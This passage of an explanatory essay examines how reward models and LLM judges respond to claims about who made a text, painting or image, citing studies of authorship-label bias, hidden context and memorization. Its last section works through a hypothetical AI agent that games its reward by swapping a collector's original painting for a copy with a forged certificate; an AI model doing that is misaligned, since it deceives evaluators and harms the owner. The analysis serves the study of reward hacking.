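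The painting needs only two features, the picture itself and its authenticity. If the picture is worth 1 and authenticity is worth 9, the earlier numbers follow:

no papers: 1 × 1 + 0.50 × 9 = 5.5
with a certificate: 1 × 1 + 0.95 × 9 = 9.55

The learner can calculate both weights from these two values if it also has her estimate of how authentic each painting is. In Lang and Forré's theory, the ambiguity disappears if adding and subtracting the feature combinations evaluators believe they see can produce every combination that actually occurs.

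They illustrate this with an evaluator who reviews computer code. She misses a security flaw in one sample and sees none in the others. Her feedback is then consistent with any opinion about security flaws, including that they are desirable. Adding one sample in which she does notice a flaw is enough to reveal her opinion, even though she still misses the flaw in the first. Similarly, if evaluators never consider whether the paintings are authentic, their ratings can't reveal whether they care about authenticity.

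An evaluator can also be wrong about a painting and still provide good evidence of her values. In an early experiment that Lang and Forré discuss, people judged videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes they gave positive feedback because they thought the hand had grasped the ball, when it was only in front of it. A learner with information about their beliefs could infer that they liked grasping. Similarly, Bredius praised *Emmaus* in the belief that Vermeer had painted it. A learner with this information could treat his praise as evidence of how much he valued a Vermeer, not that he valued van Meegeren's work.

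Features have a practical advantage, because a weight learned from paintings with certificates can apply to other paintings. But a single weight for authenticity would wrongly give every original the same bonus. To avoid this, the features would have to distinguish between kinds of object, and evaluators' beliefs about authenticity would have to vary within each kind.

Lang and Forré don't think developers can specify evaluators' features and beliefs exactly, so they propose adapting a large pretrained model to represent them, since its internal concepts may include the ones people use. The learner could then use a larger set of features than it needed, provided that the evaluators' feedback still left no ambiguity. They leave testing this proposal to future work.

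### When evaluators know more than the model

Sometimes evaluators know an object's origin, but the model's input doesn't include it. A gallery might show its experts the full ownership records but train the reward model only on photographs. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for information that affects people's choices but is missing from the model's input. Hidden context also includes facts about the evaluators. In the paper's main example, a college-admissions chatbot asks students whether they want information about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students in the United States. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather see something else, so the chatbot learns to mention the grant less, which greatly harms the students who need it.

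A reward model trained in the usual way provably ranks options by their Borda count, which is the average probability that people prefer an option to each of the others. This ranking can differ from a ranking by average value. Suppose the model has to score photographs of a portrait, a landscape and a sketch. The portrait is the original in 40% of the comparisons and a perfect copy in the other 60%. The experts who make the comparisons know which it is each time, and they always choose the more valuable picture.

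| Photograph | Value if the portrait is the original | Value if it is a copy | Average value | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portrait | 10 | 1 | 4.6 | 0.40 |
| Landscape | 3 | 3 | 3.0 | 0.80 |
| Sketch | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 0.30 |

The landscape beats the portrait 60% of the time and always beats the sketch, so its Borda count is (0.6 + 1) / 2 = 0.80. The portrait beats each of the others only 40% of the time. The reward model therefore scores the landscape highest, although the portrait is worth more on average.

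If the original were worth 1,000 instead of 10, every choice would be the same, and so would the scores. The choices would also be the same if it were worth only 5, but the portrait's average value would then fall to 2.6, below the landscape's. No method could distinguish these cases using only the choices. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that, with hidden context, even unlimited comparisons can't always reveal which option has the higher average value.

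The Borda count rewards what *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) calls "breadth of acceptability rather than depth of support", so it is poorly suited to attachments that are very strong but rare, such as a child's love for one particular blanket. It can also go against the majority. In an example from *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), red wins even though three of five people like blue best and red second, because the other two like red best and blue least.

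Hidden context does less harm if it adds the same kind of random variation to every option. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the model then usually ranks options by their average value. Origin is unlikely to meet this condition, because it can change a portrait's value greatly and a wrench's hardly at all.

Distributional preference learning gives each option a range of possible scores instead of a single one. A wide range suggests that people's choices depend on something the model can't see. One test used a public dataset in which some evaluators had judged chatbot answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. The model had no information about which criterion each evaluator had used. One version of the method attributed 89% of the variation in scores to the visible text when trained only on the helpfulness data, 77% when trained only on the harmlessness data, and 53% when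 trained on both. The drop on the combined data showed that the method had detected that information was missing.

For the portrait, such a model might predict that the photograph could deserve either a very high score or a very low one. Developers would learn from this that they had left out something important, but not that the missing fact was authorship, or which portrait was the original. Siththaranjan and colleagues also tried scoring each answer near the bottom of its range, which made one model less likely to prefer harmful answers. A gallery that did the same would value every portrait roughly as if it were a copy.

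The more direct remedy is to give the model the same records as the experts. The original portrait and its copy then become different inputs, so the model can rank the original above the landscape and the copy below the sketch. The scores still depend on how much the experts trusted the records, so the learner also needs information about any doubts they had.

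## How do current models respond when told who made something?

LLM judges often rate the same text higher when a label credits it to a person rather than an AI system. In the largest comparison of literary judgments, the label affected LLM judges more than it affected people. This doesn't show that the models value human authorship, because they would give the same ratings if they had only learned to associate the label "AI-generated" with poor quality.

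### One bus ride in thirty styles

Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style* (1947) tells one dull story 99 times, each in a different style, such as a sonnet, a dream or Cockney dialect. In *The Human-Authorship Halo*, Haverals and Martin (2026) took 30 of these versions from Barbara Wright's English translation and had GPT-4 rewrite Queneau's plainest version in the same 30 styles. They then asked 556 people and 13 language models which of two passages, Queneau's or GPT-4's, better matched the intended style.

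One group of participants saw no authors' names. A second group saw true labels ("Human-written, by Queneau (transl. Wright)" and "AI-generated, written by GPT-4"), and a third saw the same labels swapped. The table shows the share of choices that went to GPT-4's passage.

| Who judged | No labels | True labels | Reversed labels | Shift from true to reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 556 people | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% | 13.7 points |
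| 13 models | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% | 34.3 points |

All 13 models favored whichever passage had the human label, and each had a larger effect than the human average.

The Bradley-Terry model can turn these shares into a value for the label. Suppose GPT-4's passage is worth q more than Queneau's, and the human label adds δ more than the AI label does. The log-odds of choosing GPT-4's passage are then:

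true labels: q − δ
reversed labels: q + δ

For the models, the log-odds were −0.86 and 0.58, so δ, which is half the difference, is 0.72. For people, they were −0.09 and 0.47, so δ is 0.28. These are rough averages over many styles and judges, but they measure the label's effect on the same scale as a reward model's scores.

Queneau is famous, and "generated" sounds less creative than "written", so the wording of the labels could have caused some of the effect. Haverals and Martin therefore repeated the test on the models with "written by a human" versus "written by an award-winning AI", and then with "Human-authored" versus "AI-authored". Both versions produced the same pattern, with effects of a similar size.

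A second study tested whether the effect was peculiar to GPT-4's writing. In it, 14 models each wrote a passage in all 30 styles, and each model judged every passage against Queneau's. Across 17,596 judgments, the models chose the AI passage 54.5% of the time without labels, 39.9% with true labels and 65.7% with reversed labels. The difference between true and reversed labels was 25.8 points overall, but it varied widely among the 196 pairings of judge and writer. In a few pairings the judge slightly favored the AI label, and in one the shift toward the human label reached 70 points.

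### The same word, praised and faulted

The models also explained their choices. Haverals and Martin collected 5,846 pairs of explanations in which the same judge compared the same two passages, once with true labels and once with reversed ones. In 32.5% of the pairs, swapping the labels changed which passage the judge chose.

The explanations changed along with the choices. Queneau's science-fiction version contains invented words such as "astrohelicoptering". Claude Sonnet 4 cited this word as a sign of real imagination when the passage had its true label, but as a distraction from the story when the passage had an AI label.

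To find out how common this was, the researchers sorted the judges' arguments into six kinds. When a judge used the same kind of argument both times, they checked whether the argument had switched to supporting the other passage. It had in about 30% of cases for arguments about vocabulary, formal rules or genre, and in 25% for arguments about a natural voice. Switches were much rarer for originality (13%) and clarity (9%), so the labels did not override everything in the text. For every kind of argument, at least 85% of the switches favored the passage labeled as human.

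The arguments about formal rules are especially revealing because anyone can check whether a text follows a rule. One exercise is a lipogram without the letter "e". Wright's translation follows the rule, but GPT-4's version breaks it nine times. In the first study, the models chose GPT-4's version 28.9% of the time with true labels and 63.9% of the time with reversed labels. In one explanation, a model even praised GPT-4's version for leaving out the letter. People chose that version less often when the labels were reversed, 18.2% of the time compared with 38.7% with true labels, but only 31 people judged this exercise with true labels and 33 with reversed labels.

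The models shifted by 35 points on the lipogram, about the same as their average over all the styles. Someone can reasonably care who wrote a passage, but who wrote it doesn't change which letters it contains.

Haverals and Martin warn that the models wrote these explanations after choosing, so the explanations may not reveal what caused the choice. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) measured this gap. Its LLM judges consistently ranked experts first, then humans, then LLMs, then unknown sources. Yet their explanations rarely or never mentioned the source label, particularly when comparing creative writing, so anyone who read only the explanations would think the verdicts depended on the writing.

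### Health advice, children's stories and politics

In medicine, there is more reason to take the author into account, because most readers can't check the advice themselves. In *Label Effects*, Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed 40 people answers to health questions. Health professionals wrote some of the answers and GPT-4o wrote the others, but they were labeled as human or AI regardless of who wrote them. On a scale from 1 to 5, average trust was 3.80 with a human label and 3.67 with an AI label. People trusted GPT-4o's answers more than the professionals' answers, and this effect was larger than the effect of the label.

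Eight language models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, did the same task. All eight gave higher average ratings to answers with a human label, and most of the differences were statistically reliable.

Sun and colleagues also tracked people's eyes and found that they looked at the label more often when it gave a human source, and at the answer more often when the label gave an AI source. In six open-weight models, the researchers measured attention, the weights that set how much each part of the input contributes to the next step of the computation. Relative to its length, the label received more attention than the answer, and the difference was greater when the label gave a human source.

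This does not show that the models capture what people care about. Sun and colleagues also tried a meaningless label, "[TAG]", and it usually drew the most attention of all, so attention does not measure how much weight a judge gives to an author. They acknowledge that neither the gaze data nor the attention data establish what caused the ratings.

The ratings for the meaningless label were closer to those for human labels than to those for AI labels, which suggests that the AI label lowers trust more than the human label raises it. That would be an aversion to AI, which is different from the painting owner's attachment to one particular painter's work. A judge with only this aversion would not object to van Meegeren's forgeries of Vermeer, because both painters were human. The low rank of "unknown" sources in *The Judge Who Never Admits* does not necessarily conflict with the ratings for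 the meaningless label, because calling a source unknown may arouse suspicion in a way that a meaningless label does not.

Fiction gives a similar result. In *Machines Prefer Humans as Literary Authors*, Rospocher, Salgaro and Rebora (2026) used three Italian stories that ChatGPT 4 had written in the manner of Roald Dahl. They told four models that the author was a human, an AI or a human working with an AI, and collected 3,600 completed questionnaires. The models rated the same stories more favorably when told that a human had written them, alone or with an AI, than when told that the author was an AI.

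The questions covered how enjoyable the stories were, their literary value, and whether they contained violence or discrimination, for example based on people's bodies or disabilities. The stated author affected the answers in all three areas. On Dutton's view, a story's maker can matter to its literary value, but it is harder to see why the maker should affect whether the story makes fun of someone's body.

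Labels can also change which question a model answers. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) had four models write 4,800 statements on 24 political, social and health topics. Each model then scored its agreement with every statement under ten conditions, one without a source and nine with different stated sources, for a total of 192,000 assessments.

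Whether the stated source was a person or an LLM made little difference. Compared with no label, an LLM label lowered average agreement by 0.85 percentage points for Mistral, 0.53 for DeepSeek Reasoner and 0.34 for Grok 2. The label "a person" also lowered agreement slightly for those three. For OpenAI's o3-mini, the LLM label raised agreement by 0.60 points and the person label raised it by 0.67.

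The source's stated nationality affected agreement far more. When the source was "a person from China", DeepSeek Reasoner's agreement fell by 6.18 points overall and by 24.43 points on international relations. Its agreement with one statement supporting Taiwan's independence fell from 85% to 0% when the source changed from "a person" to "a person from China". Its reasoning was that a Chinese person should hold the opposite view. Grok 2's agreement with a statement supporting public healthcare fell from 95% to 0% when the source became "a person from the USA".

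Germani and Spitale suggest that the models infer what the source would be expected to believe, then judge the statement from that point of view. If so, DeepSeek Reasoner was not placing a lower value on things that Chinese people make. On the war in Gaza, it agreed slightly more with statements attributed to a Chinese source.

*Label Over Logic?* (2026) reports that information about the source biased people more than LLMs when they judged fallacies in arguments. Whether people or models are more sensitive to labels seems to depend on the task and the models, so the ratio from the Queneau experiment should not be generalized.

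### Where the sensitivity comes from

Haverals and Martin suggest two possible causes of the models' preference. Pretraining text may often mention AI-made work alongside criticism, so a label such as "AI-generated" makes negative comments more likely. Training on human preferences may then teach models to defer to people. Their experiments do not distinguish between the two.

The distinction matters for reward models because developers usually build them from pretrained language models. A reward model could therefore be biased for or against AI authorship before it is trained on any human comparisons. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) show in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* that other preferences carry over in this way. They used ten leading reward models, each built on Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama, to score every possible one-token answer to prompts such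 as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

An earlier study by the same group found that one Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to versions of "Love", while a Llama-based model trained by the same developer on the same preference data scored "Freedom" highest. Across all ten models and 54 prompts, the Llama-based models gave relatively higher scores to words about individual success, and the Gemma-based models to words about relationships.

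Christian and colleagues traced the difference to the language models themselves. If one language model finds an answer more likely than another model does, the difference can be treated as a reward:

implicit reward = β × log(probability under Llama / probability under Gemma) + c

Here β sets the scale, and c is the same for every answer to a given prompt. In a version that gives little weight to answers neither model would produce, "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models. The researchers trained their own reward models on identical data and found the inherited difference "surprisingly durable".

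These tests did not cover authorship, but they do suggest a control for studies of it. If a reward model scores human-made work higher, that preference may have come from the human evaluators or from the base language model. To find out which, developers could train reward models from several base models on the same comparisons, then repeat the training on comparisons without any information about authors. A preference that remains after the second training did not come from evaluators' responses to authorship labels.

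### Telling a value from a reaction

A judge model's preference for work labeled as human could have at least three explanations. The model may give weight to human authorship itself, treat the label as evidence of better writing, or react only to the words in the label. These explanations predict different results when someone changes the object, the label's reliability or wording, or the question.

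| What changes | If the judge values origin | If the judge reacts to the words |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of object | Large gap for a sculpture, small gap for a tool | Similar gap for both |
| Reliability of the label | Gap shrinks as doubt grows | Gap stays about the same |
| Wording of the label | Gap survives any wording with the same meaning | Gap depends on particular words |
| Question | Changes "Which would you keep?" but not "Which obeys the rule?" | Can change both |

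**Kind of object.** People's preference for originals depends on the object. The experiments above used only texts. The models' response to labels varied among those texts, but not in the same way as people's. In the Queneau study, the models' largest shifts were for the "Cockney" and "Abusive" styles, at 67 points each. People's largest shift was 33 points, for a style built on the sense of touch.

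A better test would describe a painting, a celebrity's sweater, a wrench and something that a fraudster had owned, and ask a judge to value each original and a perfect copy of it. If the judge's values resembled people's, it would value the original painting much more than its copy, the two wrenches about equally, and the fraudster's belongings less than their copies. The test should use newly invented objects, since a language model may have read about the published experiments. It could also vary age. *The Judge Who Never Admits* found that judges preferred responses labeled "new" to those labeled "old", but people tend to value an object like a Roman jar more for being old.

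**Reliability of the label.** Someone who cares about an object's real origin should care less about a label that is often wrong. Suppose people wrote half of the texts, and each label is correct with probability p. The value of a human label over an AI label should then be (2p − 1) times what it would be if the labels were always right. Taking the models' 0.72 as the value for a fully trusted label, and assuming two equally good passages, the predictions are:

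| Labels are correct | Value of the human label | Shift when the labels are swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 0.72 | 35 points |
| 75% of the time | 0.36 | 18 points |
| 50% of the time | 0 | 0 points |
| 5% of the time | −0.65 | −31 points |

The last row gives the sharpest prediction. If a judge learns that 95% of the labels are wrong, it should start to prefer texts labeled as AI, because people probably wrote them. A judge that reacts only to the label's wording would keep preferring texts labeled as human. The Queneau study offers a hint of this second behavior. Wright's translation first appeared in 1958, so some models may have read it in training and had reason to doubt an AI label on it. Even if they recognized it, the labels had a large effect.

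This test cannot distinguish a judge that values human authorship from one that believes people write better, because who really wrote the text matters to both. Telling them apart requires two identical works. Suppose a daughter writes a eulogy for her mother, and an AI system independently produces the same eulogy word for word. A judge that considered only the quality of the writing would have no preference between them, but the family probably would. None of the experiments above made this comparison. Haverals and Martin compared different passages, and Sun, Rospocher and Germani and their colleagues had models rate one text at a time. The experiments also tested language models acting as judges, not reward models trained on comparisons.

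The models seem to respond to the idea of AI authorship and not merely to a particular phrase. In the Queneau study, the preference survived both changes of wording, including the mention of an award-winning AI. In the health study, an AI label lowered trust but a meaningless tag did not. A stricter test would avoid the words "human" and "AI". For example, one label could say that a retired teacher worked on the poem for two weekends, and the other that a data center produced it in four seconds.

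Another useful test would change the history while keeping both makers human. Newman and Bloom's covered-bridge experiment did this by comparing a painting described as a copy with one described as similar by coincidence. A judge that rated the copy lower would be responding to what the painter did, whereas equal ratings might mean that it responds only to whether a machine was involved.

Haverals and Martin asked which passage matched a style, not which was worth more. On the lipogram, the label affected the models' answers to a question about spelling. Valuing origin would not change those answers, so at least part of the models' response must have another cause. This does not prove that the models don't value origin. Information about origin also affects people's ratings of quality, and many people do care about originals.

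The results look more like a bias against AI work than like the owner's attachment to her painting. The models respond to the kind of author, even on questions where authorship is irrelevant. The results so far can all be explained without assuming that the models value a particular object's past.

### A bias to remove or a value to keep

Sun and colleagues treat the sensitivity as a bias and recommend hiding the source from LLM judges. They point out that a judge that relies on labels could trust bad health advice because an expert supposedly wrote it, or reject accurate advice because an AI did. The University of Zurich's *AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias*, a press release about Germani and Spitale's work, suggests asking each question twice, with and without the source. Both precautions are sensible when the judge must assess accuracy or check whether a text follows a rule.

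The case for keeping some sensitivity to authorship is that people have it too. Readers in the Queneau study changed their choices when they knew who had written the passages. A reward model meant to predict informed readers' preferences will make mistakes if it ignores authorship. Someone choosing between two condolence letters may want to know whether a friend wrote one of them, and it would be odd to call that a defect in her judgment.

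Even on this view, the models in the Queneau study were poorly calibrated. People's choices gave the human label a value of 0.28, and the models' choices gave it 0.72. The models therefore overestimated how much readers cared about the label by 0.44, a larger error than the 0.28 they would have made by ignoring it.

Developers could score a work's quality separately from the value of its believed origin, instead of removing all sensitivity to origin or leaving it as it is. A label saying who made the work should not affect the quality score when the evaluator can judge quality directly from the work. Training a model to give the same score regardless of the label would correct the quality score, but it would also remove any value placed on origin. To learn both, developers could ask evaluators which of two works is better made and which they would rather have.

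It would be easy to check whether a reward model had learned the difference, because it outputs a number. A researcher could score the same text twice, once labeled as written by a human and once as written by an AI, and subtract one score from the other. Repeating this for originals and copies of many kinds of object would give a table to compare with people's answers. The ten public reward models that Christian and colleagues studied would be a good place to start.

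## Can a model read an object's origin from the object itself?

A model can often infer something about an object's origin, because making and using a thing usually leaves traces on it. A painting's pigments, brushwork and style are evidence of who painted it and when. Reward models pick up similar traces in text, even without the author's name. But a model can use these traces to predict what people will choose without assigning any value to the origin itself.

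### What a trace is worth

A trace is useful if it is more common on originals than on copies. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, gives the size of the effect:

odds after seeing the trace = odds before × P(trace | original) / P(trace | copy)

Suppose half of a group of canvases are originals, and a certain pattern of fine cracks appears on 80% of the originals and 20% of the copies. The pattern is four times as common on originals, so a canvas with the cracks has an 80% chance of being an original. If an original is worth 10 to its owner and a copy 1, as before, the expected value is 8.2 for a canvas with the cracks and 2.8 for one without. A model that scores canvases by their cracks alone has a mean squared error of 12.96, compared with 20.25 for a model that can't tell the canvases apart.

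If copyists then learn to reproduce the cracks on 80% of their copies, the ratio falls to 1 and the cracks no longer help distinguish originals from copies. If a copy is perfect, no feature that anyone can inspect helps.

The ways people can inspect an object change over time. Experts accepted *Emmaus* as a Vermeer in 1937, but later tests of its paint showed that it was a forgery. A model usually receives much less information than a laboratory does. A photograph of the front of a canvas can show cracks and brushwork but not the age of the lead in the paint, so a model can fail to distinguish two canvases that a chemist could tell apart.

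Some parts of an object's past also leave fewer traces than others. Brushwork is evidence of who painted a canvas, but not of who owned it later. A dress that Princess Diana wore twice may look just as it would if someone else had worn it twice. Text has a style but no pigments or cracks, and two files with identical words contain no evidence that different authors wrote them.

### Which language model wrote this?

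In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) trained reward models on PRISM, a dataset in which about 1,400 people chatted with language models and rated their responses. On the first turn of each conversation, people compared responses from several of the 21 models. The reward models received the conversation and the response, but not the name of the language model that wrote it.

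The researchers wanted to know which choices the reward models could predict from general patterns and which they had to memorize. They trained the same reward model on 25 random subsets of the data, arranged so that each comparison appeared in 20 subsets and was missing from five. For each comparison, they then calculated

counterfactual memorization = average probability of the person's actual choice when the comparison was in the training data − average probability when it was not

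Suppose these averages are 0.9 and 0.4 for one comparison. The difference of 0.5 means the reward model predicts the choice well only after training on that comparison, so it has memorized an exception to the patterns it learned elsewhere.

Verhoeven and colleagues then trained a small network to predict these probabilities from 84 features of each response, such as its length and politeness, and from the dataset's records, including which language model wrote it. In PRISM, they found that which model wrote the response was "the strongest determinant" of how well the reward models did. For memorization, only the strength of the person's preference for the chosen response mattered more.

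The reward models consistently gave higher scores to responses from some of the 21 language models than from others, and the high scorers tended to be the models people preferred too. When someone had rejected a response from a usually popular model, the reward models were much less accurate at predicting that choice if it wasn't in their training data, and moderately less accurate if it was. They had apparently learned to recognize each model's writing style, predict that the popular ones would win, and memorize the training examples where those models lost.

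These results are associations, as Verhoeven and colleagues acknowledge. Better language models may write better answers in ways that the 84 features miss, so answer quality could explain some of the apparent effect of identity.

Even if the reward models do detect who wrote an answer, their scores don't depend on the writer the way the owner's feelings about her painting depend on the painter. She would change her mind if she learned that a skilled imitator had painted it. But if a weak language model happened to write exactly the same answer as a popular one, both answers would get the same score, because the reward model's input would be the same. The reward model favors a style, which predicts the writer only as long as nobody else writes that way.

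In a second dataset from the same study, one language model wrote all four responses at each turn, so the writer's identity could not help the reward models. Instead, they memorized the choices of people with at most a secondary education, almost all of whom had joined in a second round of recruitment. The researchers think the models picked this up from those people's prompts and preferences. The models were sensitive to the recruitment round an answer came from, even though nobody values an answer for that reason.

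### Machine-written text without a label

LLM judges tend to mark a text down when it is labeled as AI-written, but they often prefer AI-written text when there is no label. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) gave five language models pairs of descriptions of the same thing, one written by a person and one by a language model. The descriptions covered 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. The models chose which product to recommend, which paper to include in a literature review or which film to buy. Some models tended to pick the first option, up to 73% of the time, so the researchers showed every pair in both orders.

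They also asked 13 research assistants to choose from the same kinds of pairs without knowing who had written each description. The table shows how often each group chose the machine's description.

| Descriptions of | GPT-4's text: models | GPT-4's text: people | GPT-3.5's text: models | GPT-3.5's text: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 89% | 36% | 66% | 29% |
| Papers | 78% | 61% | 60% | 49% |
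| Films | 70% | 58% | 56% | 57% |

The gap is largest for products. On a Bradley-Terry scale, GPT-4's product descriptions scored about 2.1 points above the human-written ones when the models judged them, and about 0.6 points below when people did. If GPT-4's descriptions were simply better, people should have preferred them too. However, only six people judged each kind of item, and the models are now old.

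One possible explanation is that each model recognizes its own writing and favors it. Żatuchin tested this with the same data in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026). The five models that made the choices had also written the descriptions, so Żatuchin compared how often a model chose its own description over the human one with how often it chose another model's. The models chose their own only 1.9 percentage points more often (95% interval −0.8 to 4.6). The test would have detected a true difference of 5 points 97% of the time.

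Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, so he has a business interest in the answer, but anyone can repeat the calculation from the public counts. The calculation suggests that the models share a preference for a machine-like style and have little or no extra preference for their own.

In *Reply to Yu et al*, Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025) accept that the models may have produced this result by reacting to "stylistic regularities" in AI-written text. They still consider reacting to style a mistake, because the style of an advertisement is poor evidence that the product is better.

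The preference for machine-like style and the dislike of AI labels have opposite effects, sometimes in the same experiment. In the Queneau test with 14 models, the judges slightly favored the AI passages when they were unlabeled but disfavored the same passages when they were correctly labeled. A judge that valued human authorship and could recognize machine writing should have penalized the AI passages even without labels. These judges either did not recognize the machine writing or did not penalize it until it was labeled "AI".

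Newer models also have trouble judging machine work against human work. Epoch AI, a research group, gave six recent models tasks from its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard the group expects of employees, and that the models preferred their own output to better human work. They could do so without recognizing or valuing their own authorship, because a model that overlooks a weakness when it writes a report may well overlook it again when it compares that report with a better one.

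### What image scorers reward

Developers of image generators use scoring models much as developers of chat assistants use reward models. One of the most influential is the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, which helped select the training images for early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion. Its only input is an embedding of the image, a list of numbers that another model, CLIP, computes from the picture, so it receives no title, date or artist's name.

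In *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026) used it to score 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art. Only 177 reached 6.5, a common threshold for high quality. These included 72 oil paintings and 60 Japanese woodblock prints, but none of the museum's 30,011 images of Greek and Roman art or its 13,269 images of Egyptian art. People value many of those objects largely for their age and their part in past lives, and a photograph shows little of either.

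The scores carry some information about who made a picture. In a collection of 81,444 images from the online encyclopedia WikiArt, 208 of 214 pictures by Édouard Cortès, who painted street scenes of Paris, scored at least 6.5. So did 168 of 170 by Antoine Blanchard, who painted similar scenes, but only one of 762 Picassos and none of 479 Dalís. Someone who knew only a picture's score could guess fairly well whether Cortès or Picasso had painted it. But the scorer generally gives high marks to realistic cityscapes, landscapes and portraits, and a good imitation of a Cortès would presumably score about as well as a real one.

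Taylor and colleagues trace these tastes to the training data. About 60% of the images came from a website for photography competitions, and about 34% were AI-generated pictures that a few hundred AI enthusiasts had rated. Baidu's *ERNIE-Image Technical Report* (2026) adds that the predictor tends to give AI-generated images disproportionately high scores, and also attributes this to the training data. A scorer can therefore favor images of one origin even when its input includes no information about origin.

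HPSv3, a newer scorer, receives the user's prompt as well as the image, so a user can specify how the picture should look. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, tested whether HPSv3 takes this into account. They collected 2,928 deliberately rough photographs, with effects such as blur, grain or extreme exposure. For each photograph, a language model wrote one prompt describing both the content and the roughness, and another describing only the content. An image generator then made a clean picture from the second prompt.

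HPSv3 scored the photograph and the clean picture against the first prompt, which specified roughness. The clean picture still scored 5.90 points higher on average, on a scale of roughly 0 to 15. For photographs that imitated film damage and similar analog flaws, the gap was 13.2 points.

In another test, with pairs of generated images, HPSv3 chose the one that fit an unconventional prompt only 38% of the time. BLIP, which matches images with text and was not trained on human preferences, chose it 96.5% of the time, so HPSv3's difficulty does not seem to come from the complexity of the prompts. Guo and colleagues conclude that training on people's general preferences taught HPSv3 to favor a polished look even when the user has asked for something else.

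This was a test of style, not of origin, although only the rough pictures were real photographs. But age also leaves grain, scratches and faded colors on a family photograph. HPSv3 might well score a clean, computer-made version above the worn print, while the family would probably prefer the print. Adding "taken by our grandfather in 1931" to the prompt would give the scorer evidence of the photograph's origin, but its response to requests for roughness is a reason to doubt that the added words would change the score much.

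### A disputed Raphael

Some models are designed to identify who made a painting. The best-known dispute about them concerns the de Brécy Tondo, a round painting of the Madonna and Child. Its owners have argued for decades that Raphael painted it. According to Scientific American's *Mystery Portrait May Be a Raphael, Artificial Intelligence Suggests*, historical research and pigment analysis had suggested that he might have. Many experts disagreed. The pigment analysis used X-rays and Raman spectroscopy, which identifies materials by how they scatter light. Such analysis can show that a painting is too recent to be Raphael's, but his pupils and early copyists could have used the same pigments.

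Researchers at the universities of Bradford and Nottingham used a neural network trained for face recognition to compare the Tondo's Madonna with the one in Raphael's *Sistine Madonna*. Rehs Galleries (2023), an art dealer, reports a similarity of 97% but argues that this does not show that the same artist painted both. Art Recognition, a company that analyzes paintings with AI, gives the figure as 95% in *Raphael*. Its own model gave an 85% probability that the painting was not by Raphael.

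The two results answer different questions, so they conflict less than they seem to. If another painter copied the face from the *Sistine Madonna*, the two faces should be very similar even though Raphael didn't paint the copy. An opinion article in Artnet News makes the related point that a good face-recognition system ignores differences between pictures of the same person, so it should also find a close match when two artists paint the same face. A system for identifying artists needs to detect those same differences.

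The strength of this evidence depends on how often other painters' Madonnas would match as closely. Suppose that before the comparison there was a 30% chance that the Tondo was by Raphael, and that 90% of Raphael's own versions of this face would match this well. If 80% of other artists' copies would also match this well, the match raises the probability only to about 33%. If only 5% of them would, it rises to about 89%. Hassan Ugail, one of the Bradford researchers, acknowledged to the article's author that they had not tested Madonnas by other artists or known copies, so nobody knows which of these cases is closer to the truth.

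Art Recognition's result is hard to check for another reason, which is that outside researchers can't repeat such an analysis without access to the company's model and data, as the news site KQ2 reports. Its 85% may be well calibrated, but the number alone isn't enough to show that.

### Why better fakes are a different test

If Bradford had tested its system on known copies and it had caught nearly all of them, that would be good evidence about copies of that kind. But known fakes are not a random sample of all fakes. They are usually known because something gave them away, such as a modern pigment or clumsy technique. Fakes that still hang in museums under a famous name have gone undetected, and they are likely to be harder for a model to catch too.

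Undiscovered fakes can also end up in the training data labeled as originals. A model trained in 1940 on every accepted Vermeer would have had *Emmaus* among its examples of genuine work, and so would have made the same mistake that Goodman saw in the human experts.

Assuming that all fakes are alike can lead to large errors. Suppose a detector passes 98% of originals, and half of the canvases it examines are originals. The table shows how strongly a pass indicates an original when the other half are copies of different quality.

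| The copies are | Share of copies the detector catches | Chance that a canvas that passes is an original | Expected value to the owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known fakes | 95% | 95% | 9.56 |
| Better fakes | 20% | 55% | 5.96 |
| Perfect copies | 2% | 50% | 5.50 |

Every row uses the same detector, which wrongly rejects 2% of originals. It also rejects 2% of perfect copies, because it cannot tell them from originals. A developer who had tested it only on known fakes would assign a value of 9.56 to any canvas that passed, including a perfect copy that is worth 1 to the owner.

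## What happens when a system is rewarded for evidence of origin?

If faking evidence of origin is easier than preserving the original object, a system rewarded for evidence can get more reward by faking it. A scoring error does limited harm while people use the scores only to describe paintings that already exist. In RLHF, developers also train a system to do whatever scores well, so the system can get reward by exploiting the error.

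### A copy with a false certificate

Suppose a collector's AI agent manages her paintings. It can protect an original and present it with its genuine certificate, at a cost of 6, or neglect the original and supply a perfect copy with a false certificate, at a cost of 2. Evaluators see the same thing either way. As before, they value any certified painting at 9.55, because they think it has a 95% chance of being an original worth 10 and a 5% chance of being a copy worth 1. The agent's reward is their valuation minus its costs.

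| What the agent does | Learned score | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Protects the original | 9.55 − 6 = 3.55 | 10 − 6 = 4 |
| Supplies a copy with a false certificate | 9.55 − 2 = 7.55 | 1 − 2 = −1 |

The false copy scores 4 points higher, although it is worth 5 points less.

More suspicious evaluators would not solve the problem, because general suspicion removes the reward for protecting the original long before it removes the reward for making a false copy. If evaluators' trust in certificates fell to 60%, they would value a certified painting at 6.4, so protecting the original would score 0.4 and the false copy 4.4. At 50%, protecting the original would score −0.5, which is worse than doing nothing, while the false copy would still score 3.5. Trust would have to fall below about 11% before the false copy also scored less than zero.

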